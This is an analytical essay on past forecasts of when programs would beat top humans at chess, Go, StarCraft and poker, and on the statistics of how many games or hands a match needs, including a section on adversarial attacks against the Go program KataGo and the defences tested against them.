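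In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish champion, won a casual game against John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who told him that a computer would beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls that this was more than half a year's salary. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he won in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the Northwestern program, in Toronto. He also won a five-year renewal, beat Cray Blitz in 1984 and lost to Deep Thought in 1989. By then he had not competed seriously for more than ten years, the Chessprogramming wiki notes, and Deep Thought's team had just added 30 new terms to its evaluation function.

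Levy also says that he published an article, apparently in the mid-1980s, predicting that a program would first beat a reigning champion in a match in 1997. The year was right, though this is his own account, from 2016. Other experts were much less sure. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human. A straight line through three program ratings the panel could have used, about 1440 in 1967, 1900 in 1976 and 2203 in 1983, rises 48 points a year and reaches Kasparov's 1988 rating in 1996.

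| Who and when | Event | Predicted | Actual | Stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is world champion | by 1967 | 1997 | Computers were starting to do many kinds of skilled work |
| McCarthy, 1968 | Computer beats Levy | by 1978 | 1989 | None recorded |
| Levy, 1973 | No computer beats Levy | safe until 1988 | 1989 | Two decades without new ideas |
| Levy, mid-1980s | Program beats the champion | 1997 | 1997 | Progress of brute-force search |
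| Berliner, 1988 | Program beats the champion | by 1998 | 1997 | Average rating gain over 22 years |
| Deep Thought team, 1990 | Program beats Kasparov | 1992 at the earliest | 1997 | A thousandfold increase in speed |

### Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's win, *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* in The New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go fan, who thought it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at the game. He said a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. According to the article, a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose one move.

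Even that figure implies much less than a century. Cutting a year and a half to three minutes requires a computer about 260,000 times faster, or 18 doublings in speed. If speed doubles every two years, computers would get there in 2033. The programmers objected that speed would not help. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and thought a program had to play "smart like a person".

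Three weeks after the article appeared, Hal Finney (1997) posted *Re: Computers and games* to a discussion list. He reported the odds on the Foresight Exchange, an online game in which people bet on future events. The players gave about a 60% chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017, so the outcome they thought more likely did happen.

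In another bet from 1997, John Tromp wagered $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game Go match before 2011. The programmer Darren Cook had asked Go enthusiasts when a program would reach 1 dan, the level of a strong amateur, and Tromp, who was close to that level, thought their answers too optimistic. He won 4–0 against Many Faces of Go at the end of 2010. In January 2012 he lost 3–1 to Zen, as *Computers are very good at the game of Go* describes. According to computer-go.info, Zen was probably already strong enough to beat him in 2010, but its author had kept it out of the match.

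Before 2006 there was little reason to expect that result, because programs were improving slowly and faster processors hardly helped them. Monte Carlo tree search then let programs use the extra speed. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Zen rose from 1 dan to 5 dan on the KGS server between 2009 and 2012. It suggests that the same program might become world champion with a few hundred or a few thousand times the computing power. But Zen's progress slowed soon afterwards.

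Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, made the most detailed forecast. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he argued that a brute-force machine like Deep Blue could reach world-champion strength in Go within ten years. Go offers about 200 moves a turn, far more than chess, but programs had become better at skipping unpromising moves. He calculated that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could look 12 plies ahead in Go, as Deep Blue did in chess.

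Judging the positions at the end of that search would take much more computation. Deciding whether one group of stones will survive may require examining up to a million positions, and a board can hold ten such groups. Hsu proposed storing the answer for each group and reusing it until a nearby move changed it, so that the work for different groups would not multiply together. The machine would then need up to a million times Deep Blue's speed. He expected a factor of 100 from a modern chip, another 100 from linking 480 of them, and another 100 from ten years of progress in chips.

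Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method. AlphaGo beat Lee eight and a half years after Hsu's prediction while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. Hsu came closer on the computing power needed. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second would be enough, which is about 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, and the machine that beat Lee had roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. The agreement is partly luck, since AlphaGo used that power for neural networks. A critic writing at the time in Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* thought Monte Carlo search was obviously more promising than Hsu's method, and the strongest programs of the next eight years all used it.

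By 2014 the best Go programs needed a handicap of about four stones against top professionals. Infoproc (2014) quotes a Wired article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, guessed that a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he said he didn't like making predictions. The journalist called this caveat wise because Hsu had made much the same prediction in 2007. Hsu's forecast, which ran to 2017, turned out to be right, while Coulom's was about nine years too late.

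In *Go-bot, go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto expected programs to match the best humans eventually but gave no date, and they noted that progress had slowed. They advised relying on the results of random games instead of judging positions. Twenty months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol using a network that judged positions.

Levy was badly wrong about Go. He had correctly predicted that no program would beat a professional in a match by 1994, but then said that programs would not reach world-champion level until about 2035. He cited the number of possible moves and the fact that strong players often can't explain why a move is good, which he thought meant programmers couldn't write that knowledge into a program. In 2016 he admitted that he had not allowed for Demis Hassabis deciding to work on Go.

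Lee Sedol had to predict only two months ahead. Silver and Hassabis quote him as saying that he had heard the program was strong and getting stronger, but was "confident that I can win" at least this time. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* thought he might win. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the checkers project, expected him to, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. All of them were judging the version that had played in October, which Lee would very probably have beaten.

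| Who and when | Event | Predicted | Actual | Stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | Computer beats humans | about 2097 or later | 2016 | Beginners soon beat every program |
| Foresight Exchange, 1997 | Computer is Go champion | 60% chance before 2020 | 2016–17 | Betting odds |
| Tromp, 1997 | No program beats Tromp | safe until 2011 | 2012 | Others' forecasts were too optimistic |
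| Levy, 1994–2015 | World-champion level | about 2035 | 2016 | Experts can't explain their moves |
| Hsu, 2007 | World-champion level | by 2017 | 2016 | Pruning and a million times Deep Blue's speed |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Computer overtakes humans | 2015 | 2016 | Rate of past progress |
| Coulom, 2014 | Win without a handicap | about 2024 | 2015 | None given |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Computer beats the champion | about 2024 | 2016 | Programs gained about one rank a year |
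| Lee, 2016 | Lee beats AlphaGo | March 2016 | lost 1–4 | Had heard it was strong but still trusted his own play |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate, from his book *Superintelligence*, used a measured rate of progress and was still eight years late.

### Forecasting sites and AlphaGo

On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) posted a question about Go titled *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* on Metaculus, a site that collects probabilities from many people and records how they change. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the forecast rose from 30% before the news of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui to 90% after it. AlphaGo had already won those games in October, more than two months before the question opened, so the forecasters were really estimating when DeepMind would announce the result.

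Forecasters did better once AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was public. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game against Lee Sedol, the forecast for an AlphaGo win was 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) had 571 forecasters. Its final figure of 98% is little evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until after the second game.

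Some people with excellent records did worse than the crowd. One "superforecaster", a title Good Judgment Open gives for unusually accurate past forecasts, gave AlphaGo an 8% chance of winning. He explained on the site that he had spent about an hour on the question and that the consensus had been wrong before. He also said that he wouldn't bet money on his figure and that part of it was "playing the game". The usual penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the result. When AlphaGo won, the penalty was 0.12 for a forecast of 65% and 0.85 for a forecast of 8%.

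The crowd then overreacted during the match. After Lee lost the first two games, 73 people on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance of winning at least one more, which implies that AlphaGo would win each game about 91% of the time. The two players' ratings implied 76%, which would have given Lee a 56% chance. He won the fourth game. That one win doesn't establish which figure was right, but the ratings were publicly available. After AlphaGo won 60 straight online games, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) settled at 1%, and no human beat it that year.

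### StarCraft and the surveys of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would match or surpass human experts or professionals at a list of tasks. The 352 who replied had all published at recent AI conferences. According to Gus Lubin's summary in Inverse, the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of winning the World Series of Poker within four years and of beating people at StarCraft within six, or by about 2022.

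The survey's StarCraft forecast was too late if the program only has to beat professionals, and too early if it has to beat the best players. AlphaStar beat professionals in December 2018, about two years after the survey, but no program is known to have beaten the best players on agreed terms. The accuracy of the poker forecast also depends on the standard used. Libratus beat four professionals in 2017, but it played them one at a time, and winning the World Series means outlasting a large field.

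Researchers' forecasts can also change a lot between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up that asked about human-level AI in general. Newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance by 2060, close to the 2058 of the 2016 survey. But the combined forecast of researchers who answered both surveys moved from 2062 to 2076. A forecaster can't use answers that shift by fourteen years in three to tell whether AI will surpass the best professionals at a game in two years or six.

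DeepMind's public statements gave little warning of its StarCraft results. Korzekwa records that in March 2018 Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, did not know whether the program could beat the best humans. When asked on 3 November whether people could play against it that day, he said it was "still a bit early in the research". The program beat its first professional in private less than six weeks later.

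The final median of 258 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* was August 2019. They gave a 25% chance of such a defeat by 29 January, and DeepMind announced the wins on 24 January. As with Fan Hui, the games had been played before the announcement. Companies have held back such results for one to four months, so a team's best program is probably somewhat stronger than the one it has shown.

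A later Metaculus question, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*, set a stricter test and ran until 30 November 2023 without a qualifying win. By the end, its 154 forecasters collectively gave an 85% probability to a date after the deadline, though this was easier to predict then than in 2019.

### Why the dates were wrong

One explanation is that people judge a game's difficulty by how it feels to play. This fits the Go forecasts well. Hut argued from what a beginner could do, Fotland from the way people think, and Levy from what experts could put into words. All three underestimated programs that learned to judge positions without anyone explaining how. Levy is the most useful case because he forecast both games. He was exactly right about chess, where he considered the progress of brute-force programs, but his Go forecast, based on how humans understand the game,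 was 19 years too late. This explanation can't account for Simon, Newell and McCarthy, whose chess forecasts were far too early.

Those three had no trend to extrapolate, because MacHack VI's 1967 rating was the first for any chess program. The experts of 1984 had one but made little use of it. In Go, measured progress was a rougher guide. In the six years to the end of 1997, the Ing Cup winners reduced their handicap against young trainees from 17 stones to 11. A straight line through those two results reaches zero in 2008, which is about seven years too early but much closer than Hut's prediction, which was off by 81 years. By 2014, extrapolating the trend could give any date from about 2018 to 2028, depending on which years were measured.

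Coulom's and Bostrom's 2014 forecasts were too late because they were based on programs that relied on Monte Carlo search, and neural networks arrived within two years. New methods like this can only make a forecast too late, so they don't explain the several that were too early. Deep Thought's builders expected to have their new chip years before it worked. The StarCraft researchers forecast 2022, but DeepMind had stopped trying by then. Both groups seem to have assumed that the work would go ahead on schedule.

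A round number may also mean that the forecaster had no real estimate. Simon and Newell, McCarthy, Hsu, Coulom and Bostrom all predicted about ten years, but the actual waits were 40, 21, 8, 1 and 2 years respectively. Only Hsu had worked out what would have to happen in the meantime.

### Which forecasters did better

Six of the forecasts in the tables, counting Levy's for chess, rest on measured playing strength or computing speed. These are the chess forecasts by Levy, Berliner and the Deep Thought team, and the Go forecasts by Hsu, Yamashita and Bostrom. Their median error is one year, and the largest is Bostrom's, at eight years. Five forecasts rest on general impressions or give no reason. Their median error is 19 years, and the smallest is Coulom's, at nine years.

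Comparing forecasters who measured progress with those who didn't makes the first group look better than it should. They mostly made their forecasts within about a decade of the event, when programs were already strong, whereas Simon and Newell made theirs forty years before it and had nothing to measure. In 2014 Bostrom used a trend and Coulom gave no reason, but both guessed about ten years, although for different milestones.

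The surviving forecasts are also a biased sample. Writers still repeat Hut's forecast of a hundred years because it was so wrong, while the Foresight Exchange's 60% estimate, from the same summer, survives in an old email. People who gave no date, like the 1984 panel, can't be shown to be wrong. Levy chose which of his own predictions to describe. Many people guessed dates for chess and Go, so some would have been right by luck.

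The evidence therefore favours forecasters who start from measurements, but it comes from two board games and about a dozen people. The evidence for these forecasters is stronger when they are compared with people who predicted "never" or "a century" than with people who made other informed guesses. Forecasts based on good measurements still had large errors. Deep Thought's team knew its machine better than anyone else, and ratings in the game had risen steadily for twenty years, but the date the team hoped for was five years too early.

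## What match results can prove

Most of the famous matches between people and programs were too short to settle which side was stronger, but a forecaster can work out how much evidence each one provided. For example, the forecasters who gave Lee Sedol little chance after his first two losses to AlphaGo had only two games to judge by.

### Short matches

Suppose a program and a champion are equally strong and every game has a winner. The program then wins two games in a row a quarter of the time (½ × ½). A five-game match can go 32 equally likely ways, and the program wins 4–1 or better in six of them, or 19% of the time. The table compares this program with a stronger one, whose expected score is 75%.

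| Result for the program | Chance if the two are equal | Chance if the program's expected score is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 25% | 56% |
| 4–1 or better | 19% | 63% |
| 5–0 | 3% | 24% |
| At least 15 wins in 16 decisive games | 0.03% | 6% |

The ratio between the two chances measures how strong the evidence is. A forecaster who thought the two cases equally likely before the match should give the stronger case a probability of 69% after a 2–0 win, 77% after a result of 4–1 or better, and 88% after 5–0. The Stratego program Ataraxos won 15 of its 16 decisive games against Pim Niemeijer, which would put the probability above 99%.

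These figures assume that the public hears about every match. If a program exactly as strong as its opponents played five-game matches against five professionals, it would win at least one of them 4–1 or better about 65% of the time. If its developers published only that match, it would look like good evidence that the program was stronger. A match announced in advance is therefore stronger evidence than one that a company reveals after winning.

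Ataraxos scored 85% over all 20 games, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points (400 × log₁₀(0.85 / 0.15)). With 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.28 points, so the standard error of the score is 0.28 / √20, or about 6 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side, from 73% to 97%, which corresponds to a lead of 170 to 620 Elo points. The match shows that Ataraxos was stronger than Niemeijer, but not whether it would dominate him, which takes a lead of about 380 points.

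The draws made that range narrower, because two draws add the same score as a win and a loss but with less variation. If Ataraxos had scored 85% with 17 wins and 3 losses instead, the lower end would have been about 140 points.

### How many games a test needs

A match can mislead in two ways. An equal program may win by luck, and a stronger one may fail to win clearly. Statisticians commonly limit the chance of the first error to 5% (a 95% test) and the chance of the second to 20% (80% power). If every game has a winner, the number of games needed is about

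n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the program's true expected score, and 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two error rates. For p = 0.75 the bracket comes to 4.75, and its square is just under 23.

| True expected score | Elo lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 382 | 8 |
| 75% | 191 | 23 |
| 65% | 108 | 67 |
| 60% | 70 | about 150 |
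| 55% | 35 | about 620 |

The program must win at least 16 games to pass the 23-game test and at least 331 games, a little over 53%, to pass the 620-game test.

No champion will play 620 serious games against a machine. At two games a day, they would take ten months, and the developers would probably have a better version by then. A program can therefore be stronger than the best human for some time before anyone can prove it. If the program gains 100 Elo points a quarter, its lead takes nearly five months to grow from one that takes 620 games to prove to one that takes 23.

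Frequent draws reduce the number of games needed to detect a program's lead. If half the games are drawn and the program still scores 55%, about 310 games are enough. But draws also pull the expected score towards 50%, so in a game like checkers the lead may be too small to detect.

### Poker

In no-limit Texas hold'em, the cards decide most hands, so a match must run for many hands to show which player is better. Players measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, and they consider a lead of 10 big blinds per 100 hands very large.

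Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) report in *AIVAT* that Claudico lost to professionals in 2015 by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Claudico's successor, Libratus, played 120,000 hands in January 2017 against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the program at Carnegie Mellon University, report that it won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of the four. A player only as good as these opponents would do that well by chance in about 2 of every 10,000 such matches.

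Those figures imply that the standard deviation of a single hand's result is about 14 big blinds, nearly a hundred times Libratus's average win of 0.147 big blinds per hand. A test with the same error rates as before would need about 56,000 hands to detect that edge. Detecting an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which is still very good, would take nearly half a million.

Burch and colleagues devised a method called AIVAT that removes part of the luck from the results. It starts from a rough estimate of how much each situation is worth to the program, and adds a correction for every event whose probabilities the researchers know:

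corrected result = chips won + sum of (average value before the event − value after it)

Suppose the average starting hand is worth nothing and a pair of aces is worth 4 big blinds. If the program receives aces and wins 10, AIVAT subtracts the 4 and records a win of 6. If it receives a hand worth −0.5 and loses 0.5, AIVAT records zero. The corrections average zero over all possible deals because each deal is weighted by its known probability. The method therefore favours neither side even if the estimates are poor, though better estimates remove more of the luck.

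The program's own random choices also add luck. A good poker program chooses at random whether to bluff, and a bluff may run into a strong hand. The researchers know how likely the program was to make each choice, so AIVAT corrects for these choices as it does for the deal. It also considers the other hands the program could have held. The opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way against any of those hands, so one real hand provides results for many imagined ones.

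Together these corrections cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten in two-player no-limit poker. An older method that corrected only for the deal reduced the standard deviation by up to about 23% in that game, which cuts the number of hands needed by only about 40%.

AIVAT mattered most for Pluribus, a six-player poker program, where it reversed the apparent result. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes a test of 10,000 hands over 12 days in 2019. Each day, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus finished with fewer chips than it started with. After AIVAT's corrections, it was ahead by 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. A program with no edge would have had a 2.8% chance of doing at least that well.

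In a companion test, two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program won by 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Its lead was statistically significant against Elias but not against Ferguson.

Pluribus therefore made a profit against a changing group of elite players. It is less clear whether Pluribus was better than the best of them. AIVAT requires the probability of each action a player might take, and nobody knows these probabilities for a human, so the researchers could not measure any individual's results precisely enough to rank the professionals.

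The corrections also let researchers bias the result, even by accident. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took the published Pluribus hands and tuned the value estimates after seeing the results. One set of estimates showed all 14 players, including Pluribus, winning about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. Other sets appeared to show that Pluribus had won, or that it had lost, each with overwhelming statistical significance.

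Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. They advise fixing the estimates before the match begins. They also found a way to give less weight to hands with uncertain estimates. This method needed up to 43% fewer hands but can introduce a small bias.

### Mahjong

Rankings settle even more slowly in mahjong. In the Japanese form, four players draw tiles at random from a shuffled set, and each game ranks them from first to fourth. A player equal to the others averages 2.5, and a single result has a standard deviation of about 1.1 places. If a strong player averages 2.4 against a certain field, it takes about 770 games to show that this player is better than the field.

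Telling two strong players apart can take thousands of games. If a program's average finishing place is 2.35 and the best human's is 2.40 against the same field, each must play about 6,200 games for a statistical test to reliably detect the difference. At half an hour a game, that is about a year and a half of full-time work for the human.

Luck moves a player's rank on a public mahjong site up and down, so the highest rank a program has reached tends to overstate its strength. Average placing can also mislead. If the other two players at a table are much weaker than the champion, a program could earn a better average than the champion by taking more points from them, even if it loses to the champion whenever they meet. Seating the program and the champion at the same tables would help, but they would still need to play thousands of games.

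### Wins over ordinary players

Developers can easily collect thousands of online games against the public, but these games show little about whether a program has surpassed the champion, because every very strong player scores close to 100% against ordinary opponents. Against people rated 1,000 Elo points below the champion, a program 200 points weaker than the champion should score 99.0%, an equal program 99.7%, and one 200 points stronger 99.9%.

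Thousands of games could separate these scores, but small errors are as large as the differences between them. For example, leaving out abandoned games lowers OpenAI Five's win rate against the public by 0.4 percentage points. An error of 200 points in the estimate of the public's strength would have the same kind of effect. The Elo formula is also least reliable at such lopsided scores, since few real opponents are so far apart in strength.

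Professionals are a better test, but only if they specialize in the exact game. Brown and Sandholm note that DeepStack, another poker program, beat professionals who were not specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. DeepStack was also never shown to beat the best earlier programs. Before facing the four specialists, Libratus beat the leading earlier program by 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands.

Public games are better for finding weaknesses, but the 3,193 teams that played OpenAI Five averaged little more than two games each, too few for most of them to study the program.

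### Time to study the machine

A first match can give the machine an advantage, because its developers may have trained it on thousands of human games while its opponent may never have seen it play. Brown and Sandholm observed in 2019 that programs had beaten top humans at Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but that people learned to beat them with more experience. They thought the training method might be the cause, since ordinary self-play doesn't guarantee the Nash equilibrium strategy that poker programs are designed to approach.

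The professionals who played against Pluribus could track its habits over the 12 days, because each of them kept the same alias and everyone knew which player was the program. Pluribus's winnings stayed fairly steady, which suggests that they found no weakness they could exploit.

Go shows how long a weakness can stay hidden. KataGo appeared in 2019, and professionals and amateurs have used it daily ever since to practise and analyse games. Its developers and users knew of no simple way to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers then trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

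The attacking program learned only from games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 continuations per move and played far above human level. When KataGo searched ten million continuations, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

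The attacker is not a strong Go player. A Go novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games recorded in *Human games*, the team's collection of game records. The attacker beats KataGo by leading it into a type of position that it misjudges, a large ring of connected stones. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before it loses the ring.

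A person can use the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, ranks one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *a human amateur beat a top go playing ai*. He studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, in results that the Financial Times reported in 2023. On a public Go server he also beat a KataGo program after giving it nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same method against several other top Go programs.

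Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, which the Elo formula would convert to a lead of about 460 points. That would rate him far above Shin Jin-seo, who needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo in 2026. The rating is absurd, but Pelrine did win those games, and a champion who knew the pattern he used could have used it in an even match.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but it recovered after retraining. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In the table, search means the number of continuations KataGo examined per move. About 64 are enough for superhuman play.

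| Defence | Search | Best new attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the ring positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same defence, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same defence, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same defence, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |

The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The resulting program reached professional level but lost to the same kind of attack, so KataGo's network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program trained that way meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

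The defences made attacks harder. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, won 81% of games when the nine-round version searched 512 continuations per move and 4% when it searched 4,096. But each defended program was still vulnerable to a slight variation of the original attack, which a person would have no more trouble answering than the first.

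Whether Go programs have surpassed the best human therefore depends on the terms of the match. They clearly have if the champion plays ordinary Go, but if the champion is allowed to learn a pattern found by another program, the answer could differ from one version of KataGo to the next. Anyone making a forecast about a new game has to specify which kind of match they mean.

### What both sides have to agree on

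A result means little unless both sides have settled six conditions before the first game.

| Condition | What to fix | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the program sees, and in what form | Early versions of AlphaStar saw the whole map at once |
| Speed | Thinking time, reaction time, actions in short bursts | An average limit still allows superhuman bursts |
| Rules | Game version, scoring, anything left out | The result applies only to a reduced game |
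| Preparation | Access to the program, time to study, changes during the match | A new version resets what the human has learned |
| Number of games | Length, stopping point, method of analysis | One side stops when it is ahead |
| Stakes | Fees, and how much depends on winning | The human has little reason to play their best |

Scoring rules can affect match results in Go. The first attack on KataGo tricked it into ending the game too early, when a scoring system designed for computers put the attacker ahead. That attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from ending a game while the result could still change, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

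The terms also have to cover the machine's own preparation. Each day of its match, Libratus identified the bet sizes its opponents used most often, and overnight it computed better replies to some of them. The program its opponents were studying therefore improved during the match. This was a legitimate part of the system, but the result applies to Libratus with its overnight computation, not to a fixed copy.

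Payments to the human players vary widely between matches. The four Libratus opponents shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better each did than the worst of them. The Pluribus professionals earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their results. They did not know one another's scores, so players who had fallen behind had no reason to gamble to catch up. Shin Jin-seo received 50 million won for each game he played against KataGo and another 50 million for each win. This came to about $168,000, two-fifths of it for wins, and he also received a car.

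### A match that would settle the question

For a game with little luck, such as Go or a strategy video game, match results under these terms would be enough to show whether a program has surpassed the best human.

1. The opponent is the player or team ranked first in the world on the day both sides sign, in exactly the format of the match.
2. The sides play the current tournament version of the game with nothing removed, and they swap colours or starting positions after every game.
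3. The program receives only what a person could see at that moment. In a video game, its speed in any five seconds of fighting stays within what professionals have shown in recorded matches. In a board game, both sides have the same thinking time, and the developers name the hardware.
4. The developers freeze the program four weeks before the match and give the human unlimited practice against it. The human may prepare with other programs but may not consult them during a game.
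5. The match has 40 games, in two blocks of 20 with two weeks between them. Both sides play all 40, whatever the score, and the program stays frozen throughout.
6. The program passes if it scores at least 26 points overall and at least 10 in the second block.
7. At least half of the human's fee depends on games won, and the organizers pay it game by game, so that the last game is worth as much as the first.
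8. Both sides announce the terms and the method of analysis in advance, and they publish every game, including the practice games.

A program only as strong as the human would score 26 or more about 4% of the time. A program with a true expected score of 70%, a lead of about 150 rating points, would pass about 80% of the time. The requirement for the second block barely lowers the stronger program's chance of passing, but it stops a program from passing on early wins if the human later works out how to beat it.

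If the program scores 14 or less, the human is the stronger player. A score from 15 to 25 doesn't settle which is stronger, though 20 out of 40 would still limit the gap to about 110 rating points in either direction. To show domination, meaning a true score above 90%, at the same 95% standard, the program would have to win all 40 games. Winning 39 would not be enough, because a program with a true score of exactly 90% would win at least 39 about 8% of the time, which is more than the 5% the standard allows.

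Poker needs the same terms, with hands in place of games, and a referee also needs to receive AIVAT's value estimates before the first deal. If AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by 90%, detecting an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands against a single champion takes about 49,000 hands. At the pace of the Libratus match, about 1,500 hands a day for each player, that would take the champion 33 days.

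## From evidence to a date

A match on those terms can show that a program has overtaken the champion, but only after it has happened. To estimate the date in advance, a forecaster needs to know how far the program is behind, how many Elo points it gains when its developers multiply its computation by ten, and how fast they are increasing that computation.

### A formula for the crossing time

The crossing time is the time a program takes to go from near professional level to surpassing the strongest human. A simple estimate is

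crossing time in years = Elo gap / (Elo points per tenfold × tenfolds per year)

A tenfold here means ten times the *effective compute*, which counts better software as extra hardware. If developers double their hardware and find a training method that needs a tenth of the arithmetic, effective compute rises by a factor of 20, or 1.3 tenfolds.

Two hypothetical programs, each 300 Elo points behind the champion, would get the same results against the champion today but could catch up years apart. If the first gains 500 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, about the rate Jones measured in Hex, and its developers roughly triple its effective compute each year (half of a tenfold increase on a log scale), it will close the gap in 300 / (500 × 0.5) = 1.2 years. If the second gains 200 points per tenfold increase and its developers add a quarter of a tenfold increase each year, it will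 need 300 / (200 × 0.25) = 6 years.

The growth in effective compute is usually the hardest of the three numbers to know. In October 2015 AlphaGo was about 400 points below Lee Sedol, and Go programs had historically gained about 246 points per tenfold increase in compute. Chess programs' computing power had grown by 38% a year, or 0.14 tenfolds. At that pace AlphaGo would have needed 400 / (246 × 0.14) ≈ 12 years, close to the decade that many experts expected. AlphaGo closed the gap in five months because DeepMind increased its effective compute by at least 1.6 tenfolds through more hardware and better networks.

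A developer with hardware in reserve can close part of the gap at once, so a forecaster should subtract those points before dividing by the yearly rate of improvement. If the slow program's developers could immediately use ten times the computation, they would gain 200 points and have 100 left to close at 50 a year. The crossing time would fall from six years to two.

The formula also assumes that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points and that points gained in self-play carry over fully to games against people. Both assumptions tend to make the estimated time too short.

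### The chance that the project ends first

The developers also have to keep working until the program surpasses the strongest professionals. If a project has a 30% chance of ending in any given year, its chance of lasting t years is 0.7^t. The fast program needs 1.2 years, so its project has a 0.7^1.2 ≈ 65% chance of lasting long enough. The slow program needs six years, so its project's chance is 0.7^6 ≈ 12%. A forecaster who reports only the six years would leave out the most likely outcome, that the slow program's project ends first.

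The 30% annual rate is only an illustration, and the choice of rate matters a great deal for slow programs. At 10% a year, the chances of survival would be 88% and 53%. The rate should be low for a team that has signed a contract for a match, and very high for a company that has just declared the challenge complete, as DeepMind did with StarCraft II. Another team may complete the challenge later, as happened in Stratego, but the forecaster then has to estimate when a new project will start and how long it will take.

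### How long past crossings took

In the table, each crossing starts with a program's first good result against professionals and ends with the first strong evidence that a program had surpassed the best of them.

| Game | Near professional level | Strongest humans surpassed | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 months |
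| Dota 2, 17 heroes | OpenAI Five wins a game against Team Secret, August 2018 | OpenAI Five beats OG, April 2019 | 8 months |
| Honor of Kings, 40 heroes | Tencent's program beats a professional team, August 2019 | It wins 40 of 42 matches against professional teams, by April 2020 | 9 months |
| Two-player no-limit poker | Claudico loses narrowly to professionals, 2015 | Libratus beats four specialists, January 2017 | about 2 years |
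| Stratego | DeepNash reaches the top three on Gravon, April 2022 | Ataraxos beats Pim Niemeijer, July 2025 | 3¼ years |
| Checkers | Chinook narrowly loses to Marion Tinsley, 1992 | Chinook is stronger than every living player, 1996 | about 4 years |
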